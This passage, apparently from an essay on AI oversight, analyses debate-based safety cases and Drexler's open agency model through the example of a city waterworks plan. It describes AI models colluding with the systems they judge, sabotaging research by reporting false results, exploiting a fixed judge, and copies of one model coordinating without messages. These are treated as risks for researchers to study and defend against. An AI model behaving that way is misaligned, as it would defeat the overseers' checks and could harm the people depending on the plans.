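Such a proof does not show that the engineer would agree with the network. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also use a simulated judge, and they note that the simulation may differ systematically from human judgment, and human judgment from the truth. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, but not shared biases. Their main worry about the simulation is that a capable model might deliberately misrepresent what people think, perhaps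 in collusion with the system it is judging.

The city could compare the network with the engineer on a sample of steps. If the two agree on 1,000 random steps, the city can be 99 percent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.5 percent of all steps. In a plan of 1,024 steps, that still allows four or five wrong verdicts. To reduce the expected number to one wrong verdict per hundred plans, the two would have to agree on about 470,000 sampled steps.

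The sample also has to resemble the steps that the network will later judge. A planner trained to win the network's approval has an incentive to find steps that the network wrongly accepts. In the Google DeepMind trial on competition mathematics, a fixed judge approved more and more wrong answers as the model learned to exploit it.

Even a network that perfectly copied the engineer's step-by-step verdicts would approve both steps 307 and 811. A network that judged whole plans might detect the conflict between them, but its verdicts would be harder to compare with hers. At one minute per step, she would need 17 hours to read a single plan, and longer to look for interactions, so the city could collect thousands of her verdicts on steps but only a few on complete plans.

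### Reasons that people could follow

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say problems in which a planner must argue in writing for its own plan are arguably the most important for safety. Debating such an argument means the city does not have to define harm in advance, but the debate still relies on people to recognise a bad step.

Buhl and colleagues ask what training by debate could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours and delivers a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The safety case makes four claims:

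1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use because the developers keep holding debates on the agent's answers and retraining it.
4. At this error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the second claim, they imagine a process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to rule on each. Debate is meant to reach the same answers with far less work. But the imaginary process could be wrong. Some truths may be known only from long experience, with no argument that a judge could follow. A false argument might also switch between two meanings of a term, as in the iceberg debate, and judges who see only the end of each branch could miss the switch. Prover–estimator debate, the protocol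 in the sketch, has no cross-examination to expose it.

The argument fails for the water plan at the fourth claim. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets ten of them, or 1 percent, wrong. It cannot carry out sabotage that requires 100 bad actions, but the low error rate does not prevent sabotage that requires only one.

The developers also can't assume that the errors will fall on unimportant questions. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much damage as possible. A planner with an average error rate of only 1 percent could assess 1,000 plans, be right about 990 of them and use its ten errors to approve the plans that would poison a reservoir.

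For this reason, they limit the sketch to low-stakes settings. The greatest damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. Retraining can then correct mistakes before they add up. If a single plan can cut off a district's water, retraining the planner afterwards may improve the next plan but can't prevent the cutoff that has already happened.

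The agent's final paper gets a more extensive check. A copy of the model debates it *n* times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false claim 1 percent of the time, three debates would all miss it only once in a million cases. But debates that rely on the same judge can share a blind spot that more repetition would not remove.

Buhl and colleagues also warn that this check might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, as in the pump clash. Their sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, so it would not cover many questions about whether a plan is harmful. To extend the approach to high-stakes settings, they suggest holding debates on possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They expect this to solve only part of the problem, and they do not consider the overall argument strong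 with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that AI researchers have tended to write them after development, to justify deployment. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. At the waterworks, this would mean looking for conflicts between pumps while drafting the plan, when it is still easy to move a repair to another month.

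### Who sees what

Drexler's open agency model uses different systems to propose, criticise and carry out plans. The problems this arrangement can catch depend on how much each evaluator sees.

A claim of safety is too sensitive for the spot checks in *How to Avoid Debate*, so evaluators who see only fragments must together cover the whole plan. They also need to know how their fragments fit together.

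For example, the city could give each of 32 evaluators 32 consecutive steps, along with records of which equipment is in service before and after those steps. Step 307 would go to the tenth evaluator and step 811 to the twenty-sixth. The twenty-sixth evaluator's opening record would show that pump A was out of service, so she could reject the shutdown of pump B without reading step 307. Each evaluator would also check that her closing record followed from her opening record and her steps, and someone would check that each closing record matched the next opening one. These checks would expose every pump clash, but they would not expose a danger to the clinic unless the records included it.

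With an opponent, nobody has to decide in advance what belongs in the record. The evaluator needs only the opponent's objection, the passages it cites, the planner's reply and any outside facts in dispute. The opponent must see the whole plan and know its surroundings. If the city withholds confidential steps, the opponent may miss any clash that involves them.

A single evaluator who sees the whole plan still has to notice the conflict. At one minute per step, an engineer would also need about eight years to read a plan of a million steps. An AI system could read it much faster, but the city would then have to trust that system or check its verdict.

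| What the evaluators see | What else they need | What the city has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | A record of everything that links the fragments | The record covers every relevant hazard |
| Fragments and an opponent's challenge | Genuine quotations, the planner's reply and relevant outside facts | The opponent finds the fault and wants to expose it |
| The whole plan | Knowledge of the plan's surroundings | The evaluator notices the fault and reports it honestly |

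Drexler observes that one capable model can fill every role. Using one model is cheaper, but it makes the roles less independent, since copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same faults. Buhl and colleagues warn that separate runs of one system might even coordinate without exchanging messages, because they share the same model.

Carrying out a dangerous plan in small steps can bring it closer to the low-stakes setting that their argument requires. Before shutting down pump B, the crew could test whether pump A was running and postpone the repair if it was not. The crew can't correct the chlorine overdose in step 640 once people have drunk the water, so someone has to catch that mistake before the crew adds the chlorine.
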